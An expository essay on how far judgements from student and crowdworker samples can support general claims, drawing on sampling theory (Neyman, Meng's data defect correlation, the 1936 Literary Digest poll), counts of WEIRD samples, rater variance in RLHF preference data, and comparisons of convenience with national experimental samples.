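# Student and Convenience Samples as Grounds for General Claims about Human Judgement

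## Who is asked, and what is claimed about everyone

Much of what psychologists, philosophers and AI developers claim about human judgement comes from people who were easy to reach, such as university students, online workers paid by the task, and volunteers. Suppose a lecturer gives 100 students a short story in which Dana promises to help a friend move house but goes to a concert on the morning of the move instead. Seventy of the students answer that Dana acted wrongly. This result describes only those 100 people on one day. Almost everyone who reports such a result wants to claim more, and each further claim needs its own kind of support. They may claim that most people would condemn Dana, that some feature of the story causes the verdict, that all human groups would agree, or that Dana really did act wrongly.

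The *target population* is the group of people a claim is about, whether or not anyone asked them. It might be the students of that university, the adults of the country, or humanity. In a *probability sample*, every member of that population has a known, non-zero chance of inclusion, as when a statistics office draws names at random from a complete register. The lecturer has a *convenience sample* because she took the people in front of her, and nobody can work out what chance any given adult had of being in that room. A *nationally representative sample* matches a country on stated traits such as age, gender and region. Researchers get the match either by random drawing or by filling quotas, and it matters which method they used.

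"Seventy per cent of people think Dana acted wrongly" is a *level claim*, a claim about how common or how strong a judgement is in a population. The class's answers barely constrain that figure. If students make up 5% of a country's adults, and exactly 70% of all students condemn Dana, the share among all adults could be anywhere from 3.5% (nobody else condemns her) to 98.5% (everybody else does). The true figure will not be at either extreme, but the class's answers don't show where in between it lies. Estimating it requires a probability sample, or a good reason to think that students and everyone else answer alike.

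Suppose the lecturer now tosses a coin for each student in a new class. If it lands heads, the student reads the original story, and if tails, a version in which the friend already had plenty of helpers. Suppose also that 70% of the first group condemn Dana and 40% of the second. The claim that spare helpers soften the verdict is an *effect claim*, a claim that changing some feature of a case changes people's judgement of it. The coin toss makes the two groups alike on average, so the 30-point gap, chance aside, comes from the change in the story. This supports the effect claim even if the class does not resemble the country. But the coin toss does not show that the gap would be the same among other people. Pensioners might condemn Dana at rates of 90% and 60%, which would be the same effect. Or they might think that spare helpers do not excuse breaking a promise, and condemn her at 90% both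 times. Researchers call such real differences between people or groups, in a judgement or in how an effect works on them, *heterogeneity*. Extending an effect claim beyond the class requires evidence or argument that the people left out do not differ in whatever makes the change matter.

A *universality claim* holds that a judgement or effect occurs in all human groups. It requires evidence from societies that differ in the things that might plausibly shape the judgement (schooling, law, religion, how far people depend on kin). Neither a bigger class of students nor a perfect probability sample of one country would provide that evidence, and a single well-run study in a society without the effect would count heavily against the claim. Miller and Laurin (2025), in *History of Social Psychology*, distinguish universality from external validity. They give the example of an experiment on racial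 stereotyping in Canada in 1995. Its external validity depends on whether it can shed light on stereotyping outside the laboratory in that place and time. Whether it reveals a principle that holds for all human beings is a much larger question. In their account, social psychologists have intertwined the two questions for most of the field's history.

The remaining claim is the *normative claim* that Dana did act wrongly, or that a system that gives advice ought to tell its users so. Even a survey of every living person would not establish this without a further premise, such as that widely shared moral judgements are good evidence of what is right, or that a public service ought to follow the public's majority view. People can argue over such premises, but no survey can establish them. Survey results still matter to anyone who accepts one. Someone who thinks a public service should follow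 the public's view, for example, needs a level claim about the public, and so faces the problem of the 5% again.

### Thought experiments and preference labels

Philosophers who use the *method of cases* test a theory against judgements about described situations. On one theory, knowledge is true belief held for good reasons. In a case used to test it, a woman glances at a station clock, sees that it shows three o'clock, and believes that it is three. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true, and a station clock is a good reason for it, so the theory implies that she knows the time. A reader's immediate judgement that she does not know it is an *intuition*, and a philosopher who trusts that intuition will amend or drop the theory.

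So far only one reader has given a judgement. When the philosopher writes that "we" would not call this knowledge, he or she is making a level claim, and possibly a universality claim, usually without a sample of any kind. Experimental philosophers put such cases to other people in surveys, and some have challenged the very use of intuitions as evidence for or against philosophical accounts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy*.

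AI developers collect judgements in another form. For example, a user might ask a chatbot whether to tell a grieving friend that her late father had debts. One answer advises telling her today, since she will find out anyway. Another suggests waiting until after the funeral, unless a payment falls due before then. A *rater*, a person who judges AI output, reads both and picks the advice to wait. The record of that choice is a *preference label*, which does not include the rater's reason.

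In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers gather a large number of these labels and fit a separate model to them, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. In the common version of the fit, the probability that a rater prefers answer B to answer A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%; a lead of one point gives about 73%. The developers then train the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

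The scores therefore summarise the choices of the *rater pool*, all the raters whose judgements enter the dataset. They reflect the view of someone outside the pool only to the extent that a rater happens to share it. A developer who describes the outcome as a model trained on "human preferences" has made a level claim about humans. If the developer also uses the scores to decide how the chatbot should answer questions about grief and debt, that adds a normative claim, which needs its own argument.

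### Counting the participants

Psychologists have counted the participants in their field's studies several times. David Sears went through three major social psychology journals for *College Sophomores in the Laboratory* (1986). Jeffrey Arnett's *The Neglected 95%* (2008) covers six flagship journals of the American Psychological Association in developmental, social and personality, clinical, family, health and educational psychology. *The Neglected 95% Revisited* (Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett, 2020) repeats his procedure a decade later on 3,447 articles from the same journals. The newest count, *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* (Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues, 2026), covers 1,293 samples in five journals of the British Psychological Society.

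| Count | Journals and years | Origin of samples | Student samples | Online crowdworkers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sears | three in social psychology, up to the mid-1980s | over 70% American college students | see previous column | none yet |
| Arnett | six American, 2003–2007 | 68% United States | 67% of American samples, 80% of others (one journal, 2007) | not counted |
| Thalmayer and colleagues | the same six, 2014–2018 | 62% United States | 42% (one journal) | 35% (the same journal) |
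| Petrutiu and colleagues | five British, 2021–2023 | 67.6% Western, including 17.7% United States | 18.9% students only | 36.6% |

The people in these samples are called *WEIRD*, short for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan coined the term in 2010, in a review arguing that such people are often unusual compared with the rest of humanity.

Arnett's student figures cover only one journal, the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, in a single year, 2007. Thalmayer and colleagues also tracked students only in that journal, because they found student samples uncommon in the other five. The claim that two thirds of participants are students was therefore fair for American work in that influential journal in 2007, but it describes psychology as a whole poorly.

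The change between the two American counts is smaller than it looks. The United States' share fell by six percentage points, but Europe's rose by four, from 13% to 17%. Africa, the Middle East and Latin America each stayed at 1% or less. Thalmayer and colleagues tracked the share of students in only one journal, where it fell a long way. They link the fall to the arrival of Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, which supplied 35% of the journal's samples, so one kind of convenience sample largely replaced another.

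The American share also depends on how samples are counted. Arnett's method, which the recount kept for comparison, records each country once per article, so a paper with six American studies and one foreign study counts as half American. When Thalmayer and colleagues counted every sample separately, the American share in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* rose from 60% to 74%. Webster and colleagues later extended the analysis to more journals and a longer period, and their results suggested a slightly faster move away from American dominance. Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett (2021) replied that this extension classified everything as either American or non-American, so it could not show whether any of the non-American growth came from the countries where most people live.

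The British figures do not continue the American series, since they describe different journals with a different home country. Within the British journals, sampling varied widely by branch of psychology. Student-only samples ranged from 2.6% in the developmental journal to 34.3% in the *British Journal of Psychology*, and 59% of samples in the *British Journal of Social Psychology* came through crowdsourcing platforms. Latin America, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa together supplied 8.7% of all samples. For another 13.1%, Petrutiu and colleagues could not identify the country because the articles did not give it. Such omissions can make a journal's samples look less Western than they are. The *British Journal of Psychology* had the lowest share of Western samples, 58.4%, but also the highest share of unknown origin, 25.5%.

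All these percentages are shares of samples or of articles, so a class of 40 counts as much as a survey of 4,000. They cover prominent journals and leave out hundreds of others, some of them regional. Most importantly, nobody in these projects reran a study on different people, so the counts show who took part but not whether any finding would have come out differently elsewhere. As Thalmayer and colleagues write, in many cases psychologists simply do not know.

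### Why researchers use these samples, and what they assume

Researchers have strong practical reasons to use these samples. Students are already on campus, and an online platform can deliver several hundred answers without in-person sessions. Thalmayer and colleagues cite the pressure to produce studies quickly and the greater ease of collecting data locally. A fairly uniform group also makes a modest effect easier to detect, because differences in age and schooling account for less of the spread in answers.

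Miller and Laurin trace a more principled defence to Kurt Lewin, one of the founders of experimental social psychology. Lewin took Galileo as his model. Bodies rarely fall unimpeded, yet the law of falling bodies explains a great deal about the falls we do see. On this view, an experimenter should build an artificial situation that isolates an underlying process, and the situation need not resemble everyday life. Leon Festinger, Lewin's student, added that experimenters should vary one thing at a time. If the aim is to test a theory about a process, a representative sample may look like a needless expense.

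I think this is a good defence of some effect claims, but it does not support level claims, because studying an idealised case does not show how common something is. Even for effects, the defence holds only if the process works in much the same way in everyone. Lewin openly accepted this condition. He held that when cultures differed in their moral imperatives, the psychologist's task was to trace the differences back to a common underlying principle.

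Most researchers who use convenience samples assume by default that people differ little in whatever is being studied. In some sciences, such an assumption is harmless. Sodium, for example, behaves the same way in Ohio and Lagos. Psychologists have more reason than chemists to expect variation, yet their field drew more heavily on work from one country. In a count of citations from 1981 to 1994, which Thalmayer and colleagues cite, American work made up 37% of the total in chemistry and 70% in psychology, the highest share among the 20 sciences compared.

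The assumption may still be true of a particular judgement, in which case a class of students will do as well as any other sample. For moral judgement, it needs some defence. Petrutiu and colleagues report that Sears found students more easily influenced than other adults. Thalmayer and colleagues cite research showing that Mechanical Turk workers are younger, better educated, less religious and more liberal than the general population, and religion and politics are likely sources of disagreement about right and wrong. Researchers have to ask other people to find out whether such differences change the answers to a given question, because a convenience sample contains too few of the people whose answers would show it.

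## What sampling theory allows one to infer

Sampling theory is the part of statistics that covers inference from the people a researcher questioned to the people a claim is about. If the researcher selected the sample at random, the theory can be used to calculate a margin of error. For any other sample, it provides an exact formula for the error, but one factor in the formula is usually unknown.

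### Selection by lottery

Take a population of 1,000,000 adults, 43% of whom would answer yes to some moral question. A researcher draws 1,000 of them by lottery. Nobody's answer affects their chance of being drawn, so the share of yes answers in the sample differs from 43% only through the luck of the draw. The typical size of that luck, the *standard error*, is

√(1 − f) × σ / √n,

where n is the number of people sampled, f is the share of the population they make up, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers, a measure of how much they vary. For a yes/no question, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share who say yes. Here it is 0.495, and the standard error comes to 1.6 percentage points. About 95 in every 100 such samples will land within roughly 3 points of the truth.

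The size of the population hardly matters. A thousand people would do just as well for a country of 100 million, because 1 − f is close to 1 in both cases. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, compares this to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the cook has stirred it. The statistician W. Edwards Deming, in *Boundaries of Statistical Inference*, gives the example of a barrel of apples, whose top layer is a good sample if the apples are well mixed but a bad one if the grocer has put the best on top. A buyer who looks only at the top layer cannot tell whether the apples are mixed.

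According to Brewer's history of survey sampling, the International Statistical Institute resolved in 1925 to accept both random selection and *purposive selection*, in which the researcher picks units so that the sample resembles the population. *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934) set out to show that the two are not equivalent, and examined a large purposive sample drawn by the Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani. They had wanted to keep about 15% of the returns from the 1921 census before the originals were destroyed. They chose 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that the averages of seven characteristics, including the birth rate, matched the national averages.

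The sample matched the population satisfactorily on those seven averages, but its averages on other characteristics were often well off. The spread of values around the averages matched even less well, even for the seven characteristics that Gini and Galvani had controlled. In Neyman's analysis, matching on the birth rate gives the right average income only if income is linearly related to the birth rate. When he plotted the two for the Italian districts, the relationship was far from linear.

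Neyman proposed to call a sampling method representative only if it allows researchers to state how accurate their results are, *whatever the population is like*. Random selection meets this standard because researchers can use the sample to calculate a *confidence interval*, a range produced by a rule that misses the truth no more often than a limit fixed in advance, such as one time in 20. A purposive sample may turn out to be excellent, but its accuracy depends on assumptions that only an extensive enquiry could test. Neyman attributed the successes of such samples to the investigator's intuition and good luck. For a study of Polish workers, he advised sorting 123,383 small census districts into 113 groups, then drawing 1,621 districts at random from those groups. Although the census figures that could have confirmed the results had not yet appeared, he could calculate that the error in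 certain figures based on the sample would not exceed 4.5%, with a 1% chance of being wrong.

Many samples that researchers now call nationally representative are purposive samples, such as online panels that fill quotas for age, gender and region. Such a panel will accurately estimate how the population would answer a moral question if its members answer like other people of the same age, gender and region, and researchers have to defend that assumption for each new question. Statistical software will calculate a standard error from any column of answers, including those of a class of students, but Neyman wrote that there is "no room for probabilities, for standard errors" without random variation or random sampling. The standard error from a class shows how much the result would vary between random draws from some larger group of similar students, not how much those students differ from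 the rest of the country.

### The Literary Digest poll of 1936

A very large sample can still give a badly wrong estimate. In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine that had correctly predicted the previous five presidential elections, posted about 10 million straw ballots, mostly to people listed in telephone directories and car registers, and got about 2.4 million back. In the final count, reprinted by the teaching site History Matters, the Republican Alfred Landon had 57% of the votes for the two main candidates, but President Franklin Roosevelt won the election with 62.5% of the two-party vote. George Gallup predicted Roosevelt's victory from about 50,000 interviews. According to course notes from DePaul University, he also predicted the *Digest*'s mistaken result, using only 3,000 people.

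In *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, Lusinchi (2012) estimates that 13.7 points of the *Digest*'s 19.6-point error came from differences in who replied, and the other 5.9 from the choice of mailing list. The usual explanation is that in the Depression only the well-off had telephones and cars, and the well-off voted Republican. Lusinchi tested this using a Gallup poll from May 1937, which had asked people how they voted, whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had sent it back. After reweighting the answers to fit the known election result and ownership figures, he estimated that 53.9% of people with a car or a telephone had backed Roosevelt, and that the *Digest* would have put Roosevelt ahead with 56.6% if everyone on its list had replied. But nearly a third of Landon's supporters on the list returned their ballots, compared with only a fifth of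 Roosevelt's.

The split is less certain than those decimals suggest. It rests on 764 people who remembered getting a ballot, and 64% of them claimed to have returned it, when the true return rate was 24%. Lusinchi also had to assume that the same correction applied to the answers of people who had replied and people who had not. An earlier rough calculation by the political scientist Peverill Squire, using the same poll, attributed 11 points to the list and 7 to nonresponse. Both analyses found, however, that Roosevelt would have led if everyone had replied.

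Nonresponse also affects polls that start with a random sample. Gelman (2021), in *The Xbox before its time*, observes that all polls are in effect non-probability samples if nonresponse counts as part of the sampling. He quotes the statisticians Sharon Lohr and J. Michael Brick, who note that many current polls have response rates well below the 24% of the 1936 *Literary Digest* poll. Lohr and Brick also found that weighting the *Digest* ballots by respondents' 1932 votes would have put Roosevelt ahead, though the estimate would still have been far off.

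Probability and convenience samples differ partly in degree. Modern pollsters invite people at random, but those people choose whether to answer. In a lecturer's class, random selection played no part in who went to university, who chose the course or who turned up that day. The poll is still the better guide to the country, because far fewer steps in its selection could be related to the answers.

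### An exact formula for the error

Meng turned this question of degree into a formula. Give everyone in a population of N people two numbers. G is the person's answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. R is 1 if the person is in the sample and 0 if not. The average of R over the whole population is f, the share sampled. The average of R × G is the number of yes answers in the sample divided by N. Dividing the second average by the first gives the share of yes answers in the sample:

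sample mean = mean(RG) / f.

The error is this figure minus the population's true mean:

error = mean(RG) / f − mean(G) = [mean(RG) − f × mean(G)] / f.

Since f is the mean of R, the part in square brackets is the covariance of R and G, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. A covariance equals the correlation, ρ, times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of G is σ, and that of R, which takes only the values 0 and 1, is √(f(1 − f)). Substituting these gives

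error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

Meng calls ρ the *data defect correlation*. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and the answer a person would give. The formula only rearranges the definition of the error, so it holds for any sample, random or not, as long as the recorded answers are people's real answers. In a random sample, ρ is tiny but not exactly zero. Meng shows that its square averages 1/(N − 1), so in a population of a million, ρ is typically around 0.001 in size.

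Suppose now that 100,000 of the million adults are students, and that 70% of students and 40% of everyone else would say yes. The true share is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 40% = 43%. A researcher asks 1,000 students, 70% of whom say yes, and takes this as the figure for all adults. The error is 27 points. Since f is 0.001, the square root in the formula is 31.6, and

ρ = 0.27 / (31.6 × 0.495) ≈ 0.017.

A correlation of 0.017 matters here, though it would be negligible in most research, because the sample is only a thousandth of the population and being in it can't correlate strongly with people's answers. Even if all 1,000 students had said yes, the correlation would have been only 0.036.

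A random sample of m people has a typical squared error of about σ²/m. This equals the student sample's squared error when m = 0.245 / 0.073, or about 3.4. The 1,000 students therefore give about as accurate an estimate of the share of all adults who say yes as three people chosen at random.

Asking more students does not help:

| Students asked | Error | Data defect correlation | Worth in random people | Apparent margin of error |
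| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 27 points | 0.017 | about 3 | ±2.8 points |
| 10,000 | 27 points | 0.055 | about 3 | ±0.9 points |
| 100,000 (all of them) | 27 points | 0.18 | about 3 | ±0.3 points |

The last column gives the 95% margin that a researcher would report if they treated the students as a random sample of all adults. This margin shrinks as the sample grows, but the error stays the same. Meng sums up this pattern as "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

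Meng's main example is the 2016 American presidential election. He compared the official results with unweighted answers from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey, using only the 35,829 respondents whom public records confirmed as voters. Across states, the data defect correlations for supporting Donald Trump centred near −0.005, which means that Trump's supporters were slightly under-represented. The usual 95% intervals contained Trump's actual share in only three of the 51 contests (the states and Washington, DC), and the errors, relative to the intervals' width, tended to be larger in states with more voters. For Hillary Clinton's supporters, the correlations centred on zero.

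Meng then imagined pooling all the polls from the campaign's last weeks, with answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. With f at 0.01, a correlation of −0.005 gives an error of −0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of about 400 people would be about as accurate. Such a correlation could arise if 95 in every 10,000 Trump supporters answered a pollster, compared with 105 in every 10,000 other voters.

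The figure of 400 illustrates how much a small correlation can reduce the information in a large sample. It is not a measurement of the 2016 polls, because nobody assembled such a pool, and Meng took the correlation from a survey that reached a far smaller share of voters. As the table shows, the correlation can change greatly with the share sampled, even when the same kind of people respond. The formula can be applied directly to the *Digest* poll, which was real. With about 2.4 million replies from an electorate of 45.6 million and an error of 19.6 points, the correlation is about −0.09, and the replies were as informative as a random sample of about six voters.

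Both calculations were possible only because an election followed and supplied the true result. Nobody can estimate ρ from the sample alone, since everyone in it has R = 1 and the answers of people outside it are unknown. For questions about moral judgement, no later event reveals the whole population's answers. A researcher who wants to know how much a class's judgements about promise-breaking differ from the country's therefore needs evidence from outside the class, ideally a random sample of the country with a high response rate.

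### Effects in place of answers

Everything so far concerns level claims. The formula also works for effect claims if each person's answer is replaced by their *individual effect*, which is the difference between the answers they would give to the two versions of Dana's story, with and without the spare helpers. Nobody observes this difference, because each person reads only one version, but assigning the versions by coin toss gives a fair estimate of the average effect within the sample.

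Fienberg and Tanur (1995) describe randomisation as the key idea behind both modern experiments and surveys. In an experiment on a convenience sample, randomisation determines only which version people read, not who takes part.

Put the individual effect where the answer stood, and the formula becomes

error in the average effect = ρ_E × √((1 − f) / f) × σ_E,

where σ_E is the standard deviation of the individual effects and ρ_E is the correlation between being in the sample and one's individual effect. (The luck of the coin toss comes on top.) People's general readiness to condemn Dana has dropped out. The error is zero if everyone has the same individual effect, because σ_E is then zero. It is also zero if effects differ but are unrelated to who ends up in the sample, because ρ_E is then zero. Coppock (2018), in *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk*, reaches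 the same condition by a different route. People who choose to take part in a study may hold different views from the public to begin with, he argues, and the study can still give the right average effect. The trouble starts when whatever draws them in also changes how they respond to the treatment.

Suppose the spare helpers lower the share of people who condemn Dana from 70% to 40% among students, who are a tenth of this population, and from 40% to 10% among everyone else. The class result then overstates the share of adults who condemn her in the original story by 27 points, but gives the 30-point effect exactly. If the share among everyone else instead falls only from 40% to 35%, the effect in the whole population is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5 points, so the class result has the right direction but is four times too large. Even the direction could be wrong, because the students' 30-point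 drop lowers the overall share by only 3 points, and a rise of 4 points among everyone else would outweigh it.

This condition is hard to meet with yes/no answers. The extra helpers either change a person's verdict or leave it alone, so individual effects can't all be equal unless the change sways everybody or nobody. In practice, researchers rely on ρ_E being close to zero, which is an assumption about who takes part. A group's starting level also limits how large the effect can be. If only 20% of a group condemn Dana at the start, that share can't fall by 30 points.

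Whether an effect is "the same" in two groups depends on the scale used to measure it. In the example with equal drops, the odds of condemning Dana (the share who condemn her divided by the share who don't) fall by a factor of 3.5 among students and by a factor of 6 among everyone else. The effect is uniform in percentage points but uneven in odds, so a researcher who claims that an effect generalises should name the scale.

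Coppock adds that if effects differ between people, the average from a perfect national sample can also mislead anyone who wants to know the effect among students.

### Raters and stories as samples

In the Dana experiment, a lecturer asks 100 people about one broken promise. If she concludes that excuses soften people's judgements of broken promises, she is generalising over stories as well as people, from a sample of one story. Yarkoni (2022), in *The generalizability crisis*, argues that psychologists routinely overlook this problem. In their statistical models, they treat participants as draws from a larger population, so that differences between participants add to the uncertainty of the result. Few do the same for the stories, tasks and research sites they also mean to generalise over. According to Yarkoni, this can greatly inflate the false positive rate, and it leads researchers to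 make sweeping verbal claims that have little connection to their statistics.

The cost can be calculated. Suppose that R raters each score the same I items, say chatbot answers rated for acceptability from 0 to 100. (R now stands for the number of raters.) Each score is the sum of an overall mean, the rater's general leniency, the item's general quality, and a residual for everything else, such as one rater's particular dislike of one answer. In the average of all R × I scores, each rater's leniency has a weight of 1/R, so R independently drawn raters contribute the rater variance divided by R. The same reasoning applies to the items and to the residuals:

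variance of the mean = rater variance / R + item variance / I + residual variance / (R × I).

More items reduce the second and third terms and leave the first as it was. For illustration, take a rater variance of 400, an item variance of 225 and a residual variance of 625:

| Raters | Items | Scores collected | Rater term | Item term | Residual term | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
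| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 10 | 4.5 | 0.31 | 3.8 points |
| 40 | 5,000 | 200,000 | 10 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 3.2 points |
| 400 | 500 | 200,000 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.003 | 1.2 points |

Collecting a hundred times as many scores from the same 40 raters barely improves the estimate. With these variances, the standard error cannot fall below 3.16 points, no matter how many items they score. Spreading the same 200,000 scores over 400 raters cuts it by more than half. An analyst who treated all 200,000 scores as independent would report a standard error of about 0.08 points, which is about 40 times too small for the 40-rater design. Neyman made a similar point about drawing a few large districts instead of many small ones. He wrote that a gambler who stakes £100 on a single even bet cannot predict how the evening will end, while one who makes a hundred £1 bets can be fairly sure of winning or losing no more than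 £15 or £20. Here, the 40 raters correspond to 40 bets, however many answers each rater scores.

This calculation is the favourable case because it assumes that the raters were selected at random. If they volunteered, or if a contractor hired whoever was available, the error from Meng's formula is added, and hiring more raters in the same way does not remove it. A developer who wants to know only what these 40 people think can drop the rater term, because the developer is not generalising to a wider group of raters.

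For the lecturer's single story, the item term is the larger problem. With 5,000 readers for each version, she could measure the 30-point effect to within about 2 points. But if the effect of an excuse varies from one broken promise to another with a standard deviation of 15 points, her result has a standard error of at least 15 points as an estimate of the average effect across broken promises, however many readers she recruits. She also cannot estimate that standard deviation from one story. Both problems would remain even if her readers were a perfect probability sample of the whole country.

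One of the published replies, *We need to be braver about the generalizability crisis* (2022), shares Yarkoni's concern but rejects his pessimism. It recommends a range of available methods, from small improvements in design to *meta-analysis*, the statistical pooling of many studies. This optimism seems justified for stories, because the lecturer can write 20 stories about broken promises as easily as she can recruit another class, and pooling experiments that used different stories allows an estimate of how much the effect varies between them. Pooling helps less when the choice of people is narrow. If every experiment used students, the combined result may be very precise but still describes only students.

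### How many societies make a universal claim

For claims of universality, the sampling units are whole societies. Suppose researchers draw 10 societies at random from a complete list and find the effect in all 10. If a share p of all societies lacked the effect, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^10, which falls to 5% when p is about 26%. So the result is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with the effect being absent from a quarter of the world's societies. Lowering this upper bound to 5% of societies would take 59 draws without an exception, lowering it to 1% would take 299, and only a complete count would lower it to zero.

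Researchers usually study societies where they have colleagues, funding and a shared language, rather than choosing them at random, and such places tend to have schools, courts and markets. If those institutions help to produce the effect, societies that show it are more likely to be sampled, and the true share of exceptions could be well above the 26% bound that random sampling would give. Choosing 10 societies for their differences makes the test more demanding, but it doesn't give a percentage bound either.

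A single exception refutes a universality claim only if it is sound. Suppose the effect exists in all 10 societies, and each study has an 80% chance of detecting it, a common target in planning experiments. The chance that all 10 studies detect it is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so at least one will probably miss it even though the claim is true. In an experiment with 30 readers for each version, the gap between versions has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. A gap of 10 points in some society is therefore compatible with both no effect there and the 30 points found elsewhere. To count as an exception, a study needs enough participants to rule out an effect of any size that matters, and evidence that they understood the story as intended. Where people regard helping a friend move house as a favour that either side may call off, a reader who excuses Dana may not think she broke a promise.

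## The same experiments run on convenience samples and national samples

Researchers can check how well average effects from convenience samples hold nationally by running the same experiment on a convenience sample and on a sample built to represent the country. They keep the wording, random assignment and outcome question the same and compare the two estimates. Nobody can observe whether people's individual effects are related to their being in a convenience sample, so the comparison covers only averages. If the estimates agree across many experiments, a convenience sample will probably do for the next experiment of the same kind.

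Researchers need many pairs of experiments because a single pair reveals little about whether the two kinds of sample respond differently. Suppose 500 people in each sample read each version of a text, and the researchers measure effects in standard deviations of the answers. Each estimate then has a standard error of √(1/500 + 1/500), or 0.063, and the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of √2 × 0.063, or 0.089. The persuasive texts in many of the experiments described below moved opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations. If a text had an effect of that size in one sample and none in the other, a test would still fail to detect the difference about four times in ten.

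### Students and other adults

The broadest comparison of students with other adults, Robert Peterson's *On the Use of College Students in Social Science Research* (2001), is a second-order meta-analysis. It combines the results of earlier meta-analyses instead of running the same experiments on both groups. According to a cover story from the Association for Psychological Science, it drew on research that had used both kinds of participant and compared an estimated 650,000 people. Students' answers were slightly more alike than those of other adults. Across 65 relationships between variables, effects among students often differed in size from effects among other adults, and sometimes in direction. Peterson found no systematic pattern in the differences.

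A gap between student and adult results in a meta-analysis is a reason not to assume that student results hold for other adults, but it does not show that the difference in participants caused the gap. The two sets of results usually come from different studies, so the gap may be due to different questions or procedures, or to chance.

Hanel and Vione (2016), in *Do Student Samples Provide an Accurate Estimate of the General Public?*, compared students' and other people's answers to the same survey questions, not experimental effects. They used a round of the World Values Survey that covered 6,352 students and 78,385 other people in 59 countries. Seven of their scales measured attitudes, including how justifiable people find bribery, abortion or a man beating his wife. Averaged over the countries, the gaps between students and others were small. Students were 0.21 standard deviations more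 accepting of behaviour such as abortion and homosexuality, and 0.18 more accepting of dishonest acts such as theft and bribery. On the other five attitude scales, the average gap was at most 0.06.

The gaps behind these averages run in opposite directions in different countries. Jarrett (2017) reports in *The ways that student samples differ from the public varies around the world* that American students found dishonest behaviour more justifiable than the American public did, while Indian students found it less justifiable than other Indians did. Most of the gaps within single countries lay between −0.5 and 0.5. Some of that spread is noise, because with about 106 students per country each gap has a margin of error of roughly 0.2, but on every scale Hanel and Vione's tests rejected the hypothesis that the gap was the same in all countries. They had expected larger gaps in more individualistic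 countries but found this only for attitudes to dishonesty. A researcher therefore can't correct a student figure from one country with an adjustment from another.

The article also covered five personality traits, but Jarrett reports that one author later asked readers to disregard those results because the measure was unreliable. On the attitude scales, students varied as much among themselves as the public did, which conflicts with Peterson's finding. Hanel and Vione point out that the non-students in his comparison were often another narrow group, such as housewives.

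None of this shows that experiments on students give wrong estimates of effects. Druckman and Kam (2009), in *Students as Experimental Participants*, argue that they usually give right ones and that the burden of proof should fall on the critic. They accept that students are a poor basis for describing the public, but they think a critic of an experiment has to name a trait that students have to an unusual degree and explain why it would change the effect. Psychologists call a trait that changes an effect a *moderator*.

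Their main support is a set of simulations. In one of them the moderator is how settled a person's opinions are, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a persuasive message moves each person by 5 − 5Z points, where Z is the person's score. Druckman and Kam simulated three samples of 200 people and gave the message to half of each:

| Simulated sample | How settled their opinions are | Average effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
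| Students | 90% at 0, 10% at 1 | 4.5 points |
| Random sample of the public | bunched around 0.5 | 2.5 points |
| Party convention delegates | 10% at 0, 90% at 1 | 0.5 points |

A researcher who computed only the average effect among students would overstate the national effect by 80%. But when Druckman and Kam estimated how the effect changed with the moderator, Z, their estimates were correct on average in all three samples. Their method requires Z to vary within the sample, though in principle even slight variation is enough.

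In practice, the condition requires more than this. Only 20 of the simulated students have settled opinions, 10 for each version, so the estimate for them is three times as uncertain as the estimate for the other 180. None of the students is in the middle of the scale, where most of the public is. The student sample gives the right answer for the public only because the simulated effect declines in a straight line as opinions become more settled. If the message instead moved everyone by 5 points except people with completely settled opinions, whom it did not move, the true national average would be close to 5. A researcher who drew a straight line through the student data would still report 2.5.

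The researcher also has to think of the moderator in advance and measure it. Druckman and Kam reply that anyone who overlooks a moderator has the wrong model, whatever the sample. That is true, but a random sample with the wrong model still gives the right average for the country, which is often what the researcher set out to estimate.

Druckman and Kam compared college students with other adults in a 2006 American survey and found no detectable difference in average party loyalty, ideology, social trust or views on homosexuality and immigration. Students differed in political knowledge and in how often they attended religious services. The comparison is weaker evidence about older adults, since only 547 of the survey's 2,232 respondents were over 25.

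Mintz and colleagues gave students and military officers the same counterterrorism decisions in an experiment. The two groups chose differently and used different information, and Mintz and colleagues concluded that students are often unsuitable participants. Druckman and Kam call this conclusion premature, because nobody had checked whether expertise, age or gender explained the gap. Whatever the reason for the gap, a researcher who had run only the student version would have had no sign that officers would choose differently.

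### Crowdworkers and national samples

Political scientists have run these paired experiments most systematically with samples from Mechanical Turk. The national samples usually came from an online panel run by the research firm GfK, which recruits members by dialling random telephone numbers or selecting random addresses, and gives internet access to those who lack it. The American programme Time-Sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences pays for researchers whose designs pass peer review to run experiments on this panel.

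Mullinix, Leeper, Druckman and Freese (2015), in *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments*, repeated 20 experiments from national samples on Mechanical Turk. The effects in the two kinds of sample had a correlation of 0.75, a figure Mullinix and colleagues gave Coppock in private correspondence. In *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk*, Coppock repeated 12 more studies, on subjects such as gun control, immigration and the death penalty, and found a correlation of 0.85 across 40 pairs of effects. Of the 25 effects that were statistically significant in the national samples, 18 were also significant on Mechanical Turk, all in the same direction as in the national samples.

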